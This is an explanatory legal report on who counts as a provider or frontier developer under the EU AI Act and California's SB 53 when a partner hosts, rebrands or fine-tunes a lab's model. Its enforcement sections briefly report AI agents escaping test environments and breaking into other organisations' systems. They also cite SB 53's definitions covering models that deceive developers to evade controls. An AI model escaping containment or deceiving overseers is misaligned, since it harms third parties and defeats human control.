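# Who is legally responsible when a partner modifies or deploys a lab's frontier AI model: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

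## What do the European and Californian rules require, and of whom?

The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) require companies that develop the most capable AI models to document their models and report serious incidents, among other duties. Assigning these duties is simple when one company trains a model and sells it directly, but often a second company is involved. For example, a lab might train a large language model and give a copy to a cloud company, which trains the copy further on legal documents, runs it on its own servers and sells it to law firms under its own name. Because both companies have shaped the product, it is harder to tell which one must provide the documentation and report incidents.

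The lab in this case hands over the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and retrain it. The cloud company's further training of the model is called fine-tuning. It changes the weights, usually with far less computation than the original training.

Both laws sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) (the Guidelines), this number is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. A model with one billion weights and a large body of training data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the EU rules for models begin to apply. The EU's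 highest tier starts at 10^25 FLOP and California's law at 10^26, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train falls in the EU's highest tier but outside SB 53. If the lab in the example used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, its model is above all three thresholds. If the cloud company then used 10^24 FLOP to train the model on the legal documents, it added 0.5% to the lab's training compute.

The computation the EU counts toward its highest tier includes more than the main training run. If a developer has a model generate 100 texts, trains on the best 10 and does not publish them, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. Safety testing does not count, nor do failed experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge.

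### Five arrangements between a lab and a partner

A partner is a separate company that has the lab's permission to host, integrate, modify or resell the model. Five arrangements are common enough to need separate treatment:

- The partner reaches the model through the lab's interface. The weights stay on computers that the lab controls, and the partner's software sends in text and gets text back. Some labs also let customers fine-tune this way: the customer uploads examples, and the lab's machines train a separate version on them.
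- The partner hosts the weights. It runs an unchanged copy on its own or rented computers and serves customers from there.
- The partner has a licence to modify the weights and does the fine-tuning itself.
- The partner sells the model under its own name. It may have changed the model first or left it alone, and it need not hold the weights at all.
- One company develops a model on another's behalf. A client orders the model, a contractor trains it, and the client brings it to market.

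The arrangements can overlap, as with the cloud company in the example, which hosts, modifies and rebrands the model. The lab's control after the handover depends on whether it kept the weights. If it did, it can switch off a dangerous version itself. Otherwise, it has to rely on its contract and the partner's cooperation.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act's duties for models fall on the "provider", wherever it is based. The provider is the company that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time, whether through an interface, a download, a cloud service or a finished chatbot.

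A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's indicative test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not meet the definition, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, but a versatile model may qualify with less than 10^23 FLOP.

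Every provider has four duties under Article 53, which the European Commission explains in its published answers to common questions. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation up to date, covering the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and hand it to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement arm for AI models) on request
- give companies that build on the model what they need to know, including its intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical formats, integration requirements and the origin of its training data
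- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the reservations of rights holders who do not want their works used
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the Union must also appoint a representative there before it places the model on the market. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, but only if they publish the weights and charge nothing for access. The exemption does not cover a lab that sells a partner a private licence, or any provider of a systemic-risk model, the Act's term for a general-purpose model in the highest tier.

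A model is presumed to belong to that tier once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model below that figure. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers allocate computing power before they begin training, the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts, so the notice can be due long before the model is finished. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The provider cannot base that argument on safeguards, because the Commission's view is that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they address.

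Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

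Partnerships make these rules harder to apply, as the cybersecurity duty shows. Once a partner hosts a copy of the model, some of the computers that need protecting belong to the partner, and the lab can secure them only through the terms it negotiates.

These duties last throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission says begins at the start of the main training run and covers anything the provider later does to the model or has others do on its behalf. The provider must keep its documentation current and continue to assess risks. A partner that modifies the model independently becomes a provider in its own right if the change is significant. The Commission's rough threshold for a significant change is one that uses a third of the original training compute.

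Providers can show that they meet Articles 53 and 55 by following a code of practice that the AI Office and the member states' AI board have assessed as adequate. Providers that choose another route must explain it to the AI Office and may face more requests for information.

### Duties under SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law covers fewer models than the AI Act and addresses a narrower subject, catastrophic risk. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful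 human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one that is broadly trained and adaptable) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Its duties fall on the frontier developer, in essence anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A company can therefore be a frontier developer before it releases anything, whereas it becomes a provider under the EU AI Act only when it puts a model on the market under its own name.

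Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must:

- publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact it
- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert a suitable authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
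- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith
- refrain from silencing or punishing employees in charge of safety risks who report serious dangers or violations, and inform those employees of their rights.

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it gives an outside party access to use, change or copy the model, or to combine it with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and deaths or injuries that result from weights being stolen or tampered with or from loss of control over a model. They also include cases, even without injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed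 to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must do all of the above, and must also:

- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains among other things how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and handles risks from its own internal use of models
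- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days together with the reasons for it
- add to each transparency report a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule
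- make no materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework
- run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, with monthly updates to the employee who raised one.

Under SB 53, developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike the EU AI Act, SB 53 does not require a copyright policy or a separate set of information for companies that build on a model. A partner in California gets the public transparency report and any other information its contract with the lab provides.

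### Enforcement and penalties

Only the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, enforces the EU duties on model providers. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards and have a model recalled. It can also fine a provider for intentional or negligent infringements, up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the wording reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a provider can also be fined for ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly.

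The two ceilings are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A lab with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million. For a small partner that counts as a provider, the fixed ceiling of €15 million applies. If the partner's annual turnover is €40 million, the maximum fine would be more than a third of it. The Commission may reduce a fine in light of commitments made under the code of practice.

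An AI product often has a different supervisor from the model it is built on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office supervises an AI system when the same company provides both the system and the underlying model, or when the system is part of one of the largest online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report infringements by its provider, such as failing to give them the model's documentation.

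SB 53's penalties are much smaller. In AGORA's copy of the law, fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish its transparency report and report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so. Under the whistleblower rules, however, employees can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation and recover their legal fees if they win.

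### Dates and the state of enforcement

The EU duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's powers to investigate and fine began on 2 August 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force six days earlier and postponed other parts of the Act. The amended text keeps the 3% ceiling on fines, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission has also adopted an implementing regulation on how it will use its powers to evaluate models and to fine.

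On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers before the EU authorities, describes the requests as the end of a very cooperative period (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In his reading, the Office now expects providers to have already worked out whether the rules apply to them, and to have their documents and representative in place. A partner that has never asked itself whether it is a provider would struggle to answer such a request. But the Office's capacity is limited. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday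 with a 36-person team*).

The first individual cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the AI Office was looking into the incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission said publicly that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

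Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a developer uses for research or prototyping before placing them on the market, but the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the main training run. A formal case would be the first test of the Commission's interpretation.

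It would tell partners little about their own position, because both incidents happened in the labs' own testing. Enforcement reports up to 6 December 2026 mention no ruling by the Commission or a court on whether a company that hosts, rebrands or modifies another's model is its provider. Less information is public in California, where incident reports are exempt from the public records law and the Office of Emergency Services begins its yearly anonymised summaries only in January 2027. The question could come before a Californian judge in a penalty suit by the Attorney General or in an employee's retaliation claim, because in both the defendant must be a frontier developer.

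### The legal standing of the Guidelines

Without court rulings, a partner in the EU has to rely on the Act and the Guidelines. The Act contains no test for when a modifier becomes a provider, and the European Commission devised the one-third measure itself. The Commission states that the Guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also states that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines, case by case, and that it may amend or withdraw them. A partner that stays within them can therefore expect the AI Office not to act against it on that point while the current text stands, but it cannot be sure that the Court will agree. Under the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court can review every Commission decision under the Act and has unlimited jurisdiction over penalties, so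 it can change the amount of a fine as well as annul it.

The Guidelines also cover only the AI Act and do not determine who is liable for damage. If the cloud company's legal assistant gives ruinous advice, the law firm's claim for compensation depends on contract law, product liability and negligence. A court could hold the lab, the cloud company or both liable, regardless of which is the provider under the Act. SB 53 likewise adds its duties to those under other laws and does not limit existing rights or remedies.

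## Who is the EU provider when a partner serves or rebrands a model unchanged?

When a partner runs or resells a lab's model without changing the weights, the lab usually remains the model's only provider under the EU AI Act. The partner becomes the provider if it commissioned the model and brought it to market itself. In the European Commission's view, the partner also becomes the provider if the lab clearly kept the model out of the EU and the partner sold a product built on it there. Some lawyers argue that a partner also becomes the provider when it sells a modified model under its own name, but that argument is hard to extend to an unmodified model.

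The Act's rules for AI models bind only the model's provider, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions. A partner that is not the provider therefore has none of the duties in Articles 53 to 55, however many customers it serves. It may still have duties for the product it builds, because the Act's rules for AI systems, which combine a model with other parts such as a user interface, cover providers, importers, distributors and professional users.

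### The definition, part by part

To be a provider under Article 3(3), a company must meet three conditions: it develops the model or has it developed, it places the model on the market, and it does so under its own name or trademark. Different companies often meet different conditions. For convenience, *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), an academic paper on AI-based search, calls the company that builds a model the developer and the company that puts it on the market the provider. The Act does not separate the roles this way. A partner that markets a model it neither built nor commissioned would be a provider in the paper's terms, but it does not meet the Act's first condition.

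Under Article 3(9), placing a model on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time. Under Article 3(10), making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the supplier charges for it. If a lab has offered a model to EU customers since January and a partner starts selling the same model in June, the partner makes it available but does not place it on the market.

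The Act does not define "commercial activity". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a chapter of a legal commentary, takes the term's meaning from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. There it means supplying goods in a business-related context. A non-profit can also meet that description, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies the product and what it intends.

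A new product name or version number does not change a model's compliance deadline, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one main training run as the same model. Suppose a lab first sold a model in the EU in June 2025 and a partner launches it unchanged under a different name in December 2026. Under the Commission's approach, this is still the June 2025 model, and the lab has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

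### Which supply comes first

The Guidelines list interfaces, downloads, cloud services and chatbots as ways of placing a model on the market, along with software libraries, physical copies, mobile apps, copies on a customer's own computers and some internal uses.

The list covers how a model reaches the market, and separate examples cover who the provider is. If one company develops a model and uploads it to another company's online repository, the developer is the provider. The repository's operator takes on no duties for the model, even though its servers deliver every copy.

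Unlike a repository, a cloud partner runs the model, sets prices and bills the customers, and none of the Commission's examples of providers covers a host that sells access like this. Under another passage of the Guidelines, however, the developer is still the provider, because making a model available for the first time on the Union market, even to a single other company, counts as placing it on the market.

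For example, suppose a lab copies its weights to a cloud company's data centre in Dublin on 1 March. The cloud company opens the service to customers on 1 April, and the lab launches its own chatbot in the EU on 1 May. The lab placed the model on the market on 1 March if the cloud company counts as its customer, or on 1 April if the cloud company counts only as a host, like a model repository. The lab is the provider in both cases, but a lab from outside the EU needs an EU representative in place by the date that applies. Because either date could apply, such a lab should appoint one before 1 March.

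The lab therefore remains the model's provider even though the partner in Dublin holds a complete copy of the weights and decides who may use it. The lab still answers to the AI Office for the model. The same would be true if the lab had kept the weights and given the partner access through an API.

### Models built to order

If company A commissions a model from company B and places it on the market, however, the European Commission treats A as the provider. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran likewise reads the draft Guidelines to mean that a company that develops a model for a customer who then markets it is not the provider.

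The client, not the contractor, must provide technical documentation to the AI Office and publish a summary of the training content. But the contractor may be the only party that knows what data went into the model, so the client needs a contract that requires the contractor to supply the necessary information and keep it current.

It can be difficult to establish whether a contractor that trained a model was working for a client. According to the European Commission, the company that trains a model may not be in charge of its development contractually, economically or technically. The Commission decides case by case under whose authority the training took place, and the contract is only one of the factors.

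If a lab trains a model on its own initiative and then sells a telecoms company the exclusive right to offer it in Europe, the telecoms company probably did not have the model developed, because the model existed before the order. This is probably true even if the contract calls the lab its contractor. The answer would probably be different if the telecoms company had written the specification, paid for the training run and been able to stop it. The Commission has published no test for arrangements in between, such as a training run the two companies jointly fund and direct.

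When a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts. A member that later offers the unchanged model to its own customers is in the same position as any other partner, because the consortium released it first.

### Labs that stay out of the EU

A lab in California might license a model to a company in Toronto, which builds a chatbot on it and sells the chatbot in France. Under the Guidelines, the model counts as placed on the Union market once the chatbot is on sale there, and the lab is the model's provider even though it has supplied nobody in the Union. The Commission reasons that all general-purpose models used in the Union should comply with the Act.

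The lab can avoid this result by clearly and unequivocally excluding the Union market. The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model, including its integration into products intended for the Union. If the Toronto company sells the chatbot in France despite the exclusion, it is the provider of the model.

The rule also covers products that a partner builds for its own use in the Union, which the Act counts as "putting into service". If the Toronto company never sells the chatbot but gives it to staff in its Paris office, it can still become the provider of the underlying model.

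The law firm Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025) advises US labs that want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. Its summary describes the exception as one for non-EU developers, but under the Guidelines the exception depends on where the lab first supplies its partner. A Californian lab that licenses its model to a company in Berlin for products sold in Germany has placed it on the Union market directly.

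Several points remain open:

- The Guidelines contain no model wording for an exclusion. A lab that forbids European use but knowingly collects fees on European sales may find it hard to show that its exclusion was unequivocal.
- The rule is written for partners that build the model into a product. It does not mention a partner outside the Union that sells European customers access to the bare model. The Commission's stated aim suggests the same treatment.
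- An exclusion in one contract should not help a lab that already supplies the same model in the EU by another route, because the first supply has already happened.

The rule also has a weak basis in the Act. Under Article 3(3), a provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and the Toronto company did neither, although it brought the model to the Union market. If the Court of Justice applied the definition literally, the model might have no provider, because the lab that developed it kept it off that market. The Commission's reading closes that gap. A partner should plan on the rule applying, even though the Court might reject it.

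A partner that becomes the provider in this way has a heavier burden than one that becomes a provider by modifying a model. A partner that modifies a model need only cover the modification in its documentation and training summary. The Guidelines include no similar relief for a partner that has changed nothing. That partner would have to document a training run it did not carry out and summarise data it may never have seen. For a systemic-risk model, it would also take on the additional duties that apply to such models.

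The partner could hardly do this without the lab's help, and a lab that has excluded the EU has little reason to help. A partner that wants to sell in the EU should therefore check the licence for an exclusion before starting work on the product. If it finds one, it can ask the lab to lift it or supply the documentation.

### When internal use counts

A company can place a model on the market without giving anyone else access to it. The Guidelines treat using a model in an internal process as placing it on the market if the process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. The rule comes from Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, which exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes and neither condition is met.

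Weil gives two examples of companies that develop models for their own staff. The first is a financial technology company whose general-purpose model helps staff with tasks such as investment recommendations. Clients never use the model, but it is essential to the service they receive and influences their results, so the company is its provider. The second company's model only helps employees draft internal reports and summarise their work, so the Act's rules for models do not apply.

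Both companies developed their own models, so a partner that uses a lab's model internally is usually in a different position. In the European Commission's example, an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already available in the Union is not the provider and does not have to check that the model complies. The same should be true of a bank that runs an unchanged, licensed copy to help it decide on loans. The bank's use affects people's rights, but the lab has already placed the model on the market. But an insurer that has a contractor train a new general-purpose model for its claims department would be the provider, even if it used the model only internally.

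Some business guidance does not make this distinction. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for companies, states that a company is generally a provider if it runs a language model on its own servers for its employees, even if it makes no substantial changes to the model. The guide covers AI applications, for which the Act has separate rules. If this statement were applied to who provides the model, it would contradict the Commission's example of the employer.

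The dispute over OpenAI's 2026 incident has also made it urgent to settle whether the Act covers a model that a lab uses internally but has not released. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model available only inside the company. In the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house.

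Pistillo sets out two ways to reach that conclusion. The first is to read "use on the Union market" as including use in the provider's own business. Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market". The reading would also remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

Pistillo finds the second argument more persuasive. Labs rarely use a model without connecting it to software, data and tools, which makes it part of an AI system. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. Putting a system into service includes the provider's own use of it in the Union, so a lab could trigger the duties by giving staff in an EU office an internal coding assistant.

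The opposing argument relies on the Act's exclusion of models still in research or prototyping. Zhang Ying calls this a structural gap in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Commission's first requests for information. The duties depend on a market release, so it is debatable whether they apply to a model in internal testing that the lab never meant to release.

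Neither of Pistillo's readings fits easily with the exemption in Recital 97 for purely internal processes. If every business use counted, or every use within a system, hardly anything would be left to exempt. The test in the European Commission's Guidelines is easier to defend. Under that test, internal use counts "at least if" it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects people's rights. This may already cover much of what labs do. If a lab's engineers depend on an unreleased model to write the software the lab sells, that model is arguably essential to a product for third parties. The words "at least if" also allow the Commission to count other internal uses.

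For partnerships, the dispute mainly affects when the lab's duties begin. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. If such internal use takes place in the Union and counts as placing on the market, the lab is already the provider when it signs its first partner. The partner's later launch could not then be the first supply, even if the public had not known about the model before.

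### A new name on an unchanged model

Suppose the cloud company sells the lab's unchanged model to European law firms as its own assistant and never mentions the lab, a practice known as white-labelling. The cloud company meets one condition in Article 3(3) because it uses its own name, but it did not develop the model or have it developed. If the lab had already supplied the model in the Union, even if only to the cloud company, the cloud company did not make the first supply either.

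The Guidelines support this reading. They treat the developer that first supplies the model to another company in the Union as the provider, regardless of whose name the final customers see. The company that builds the product may be the product's provider, but this does not make it the model's provider.

The name condition could cause difficulty if the lab had never released the model under its own name. A literal reader could argue that the lab did not place the model on the market under its own name and that the cloud company did not develop it, so the model would again have no provider. A court could avoid this by accepting the lab's name in the licence agreement as sufficient, or by relaxing the development condition and holding the cloud company responsible. The first solution is closer to the Guidelines and leaves the duties with the lab, which has the information.

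The argument for making the partner the provider comes from product law. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick concludes that the original provider implicitly remains responsible for the model when a partner's changes are too small to make the partner a provider under the Commission's measure of training compute. But Orrick says the Blue Guide suggests an exception when the modified model reaches the market under the partner's name or trademark.

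Orrick makes this argument only for modified models. Likewise, the Blue Guide passage that the European Commission quotes in the Guidelines allows a product to count as new after "important changes or overhauls" that aim to alter its original performance, purpose or type. The quoted passage does not mention names, and a model that is only rebranded has had no such changes.

The argument could still extend further than Orrick takes it. If putting its name on the model makes the partner responsible, it should not matter whether the partner also adjusted the weights. This view has a practical case, since customers and authorities may know only the name on the product. But a partner that has changed nothing has no information of its own to add about the model's training, so making it a provider would duplicate the lab's duties without producing new documentation.

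Orrick recommends that labs consider adding a licence clause under which a partner that releases a modified model under its own name becomes the provider. Such a clause can settle which company pays for compliance, but it cannot bind the Commission, which has to apply the Act's definition of a provider.

The Act has an express rule on rebranding for high-risk AI systems but not for general-purpose models. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider. High-risk systems include certain tools used in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement. If the cloud company put its name on a recruitment tool in that category, it would become the tool's provider even if it changed nothing else.

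The history of the Act makes this difference more significant. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022), a paper on the Commission's 2021 draft, quotes an earlier version of the rule, then in Article 28. It already applied to companies that marketed a high-risk system under their own name, changed its purpose or substantially modified it. The draft therefore already contained a rule on names when legislators added the provisions on general-purpose models, and they did not extend the rule to those models.

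This evidence is good but not conclusive. Veale and Quintais (2026), in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, find a significant number of unclear points, tensions and contradictions in the provisions on models, including conflicts with the guidance, so the missing rule may be an oversight. A court that thought so could follow the approach of Article 25, but it would be adding a duty, enforceable by fines, that the legislators did not write.

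The academic argument closest to Orrick's also starts from modification. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) combines Article 3(3) with Recital 97, which says that companies may modify or fine-tune models into new ones. It concludes that a company that places a modified model on the market may become its provider. This reasoning does not apply to a model that has only been renamed, because only a new model can have a new developer and a new first supply.

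Agent Liability EU, an anonymous compliance website, reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems. It argues that a company that only rebrands another's system has not developed it and is more likely an importer or distributor. The rules for models have no importer or distributor roles, so a company that rebrands an unchanged model would have no role under them.

The better reading is therefore that rebranding alone does not make a partner the provider of a model that the lab has already supplied in the EU. With modest effort, a cautious partner can still prepare for a different ruling by asking for a contractual right to the lab's technical documentation and training summary, and for notice if the lab withdraws the model from the EU. It will probably need some of that information anyway, because companies that build on the rebranded model are entitled to documentation from the provider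 and will ask the partner for it if they do not know who the lab is.

The following table applies the rules to four cases in which nobody has changed the model since its developer finished it.

| Case | Provider of the model | Reason | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud hosting:** a cloud company runs the lab's weights in Dublin and sells access in the EU | The lab | The lab developed the model and supplied it first, either to the cloud company or through it | Little, as long as the lab supplies the model for the Union market |
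| **White-label assistant:** a partner sells the lab's model in the EU under its own brand | The lab | The partner neither developed the model nor supplied it first | A court could decide that the name is enough, by analogy with Article 25 or by extending Orrick's argument |
| **Commissioned model:** a contractor trains a model for a client, which markets it in the EU under its own name | The client | The client had the model developed and made the first supply | Evidence that the contractor trained the model on its own authority and only licensed it to the client |
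| **Lab that stays out of the EU:** the lab licenses the model to a partner in Toronto, which sells a product built on it in France | The partner, if the lab clearly and unequivocally excluded the Union market; otherwise the lab | The Commission's rule on market exclusion | The lab already supplies the model in the EU by another route, or the Court rejects the rule because the partner developed nothing |

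## When does modifying a model make the partner an EU provider?

The European Commission considers a partner that modifies a lab's model to be the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The main sign of this is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. Few partners reach that level today. But the threshold can be much lower if the lab does not disclose how much compute it used, and for some combinations of lab and partner, the rules do not make clear whether the partner becomes the provider.

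The test comes from section 3.2 of the Guidelines. A partner's lawyer would first ask who is legally making the change, then whether the change is significant, and then how the compute used for it compares with the compute used to train the original model. A partner that meets the test has duties only if it also places the modified model on the Union market.

### Who is making the change

The test applies only to a downstream modifier, meaning a company that is neither the original provider nor acting on its behalf. If the lab changes its own model, or has others change it on the lab's behalf, the result still counts as the same model, even if the work takes as much compute as the original training. The European Commission chose this approach because it found it hard to tell which changes matter.

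The 2025 consultation draft was stricter with labs than the final text. Under the draft, a lab's own changes would have produced a distinct model once they used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The final text dropped that rule and applies the compute test only to downstream actors, according to Orrick's comparison of the two versions in *EU Commission* (2025).

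A company can therefore modify a model heavily without becoming its provider if it does the work for the lab. Suppose a lab hires a data company to train its model on medical texts, and the lab then sells the resulting model. The lab remains the provider even if the data company holds a full copy of the weights.

Where it is unclear whether the lab or the partner is modifying the model, the Commission decides case by case. According to a footnote in the Guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor, for example in fine-tuning through an interface. The footnote does not state who the modifier is in that case, but the natural reading is that it is the lab if the lab keeps control. Suppose a bank uploads its customer letters and the lab trains a separate version of the model on them, using its own machines and keeping control of the weights throughout. On this reading, the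 bank would not become a provider, however much compute the training used.

The bank could also be seen as the one that modified the model. It chose the data, decided what the model should learn and paid for the result, so the lab was arguably working for the bank. The Commission can consider the contract as well as technical control. The question hardly matters for ordinary jobs, which use far less than a third of the original compute. It would matter if a lab let a large customer run months of training on the lab's machines.

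A company can possess a model's weights without controlling them. For example, a cloud company may store the weights in its data centre while the lab holds the encryption keys and starts every training run. The lab is then more plausibly the modifier. But if the cloud company has a licence to change the weights and does so on its own initiative, it is a downstream modifier.

### What counts as a significant change

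A downstream modifier becomes the provider only if its version differs significantly from the original in how general or capable it is, or in how much systemic risk it poses. The law firm CMS's guide, *General-purpose AI models*, calls this the core test and the compute figure a rule of thumb. The Guidelines do not define "significant" or give examples of changes that do or do not qualify.

The Commission's publications differ on how much a modifier's status as a provider depends on compute. The Guidelines call the one-third figure an "indicative criterion" and require a case-by-case assessment. A shorter Q&A on the Commission's website says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

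Suppose a partner trains a model on a small collection of virology protocols, and the model becomes much more able to help with a biological weapon. That is a significant change in systemic risk, even if the training used only 0.1% of the original compute. The partner could be the provider under the Guidelines, but would not be under the website's wording.

The Guidelines should prevail, because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Orrick also reads them to mean that factors other than compute could make a partner a provider. But the AI Office would struggle to justify fining a partner far below the compute threshold, because the Commission has told developers that most fine-tuning will not make them providers.

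A partner above the compute threshold could argue that its training barely changed the model. Section 3.2 doesn't expressly exempt such a partner, but the partner can rely on the rule that only a significant change makes it a provider. To support this argument, it would need test results from before and after the modification. The duties of model providers apply only to general-purpose models, so a partner that turns a language model into one that can only transcribe speech doesn't have those duties for the resulting model.

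### One third of the original compute

If the original model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If it took 2 × 10^26, like the model that the cloud company fine-tuned on legal documents, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25. The cloud company used 10^24, so it would have to use about 67 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

The Guidelines offer a formula for translating these numbers into hardware:

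C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed it achieves. The Guidelines use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100, a widely used AI processor, and assume 50% utilisation. At that rate, 1,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, so a partner would need about 13,000 of them to reach 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time.

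The European Commission chose a relative line so that the rule would treat large and small models equally. Its reasoning follows from a second formula, which gives the approximate compute for some large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words on which the model trains. Training a model with 2.5 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A model ten times as large takes ten times as much compute to train on the same text, both in the original training and in any later training.

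The consultation draft set a fixed threshold for downstream modifiers of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran. Under that threshold, a partner could have trained the smaller model on about 220 billion tokens before becoming a provider, but the larger one on only about 22 billion. Under the relative threshold, the limit is 4 trillion tokens for both. In the simplest case, a partner therefore becomes a provider if it trains the model on more than a third as much text as the lab did.

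The Commission expects a modification of that size to justify giving the partner a provider's duties, for three reasons. Authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know how its properties have changed. The partner will probably have used a large amount of data, so the copyright policy and the training summary are relevant. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the lab could not reasonably have foreseen how the modification would change the risk.

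These reasons support having a threshold, but the Commission does not explain why it should be a third rather than a quarter or a half. The Commission describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking and says that few modifications may currently meet it. In *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the law firm Slaughter and May also considers the threshold quite high.

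### When the lab does not disclose its compute

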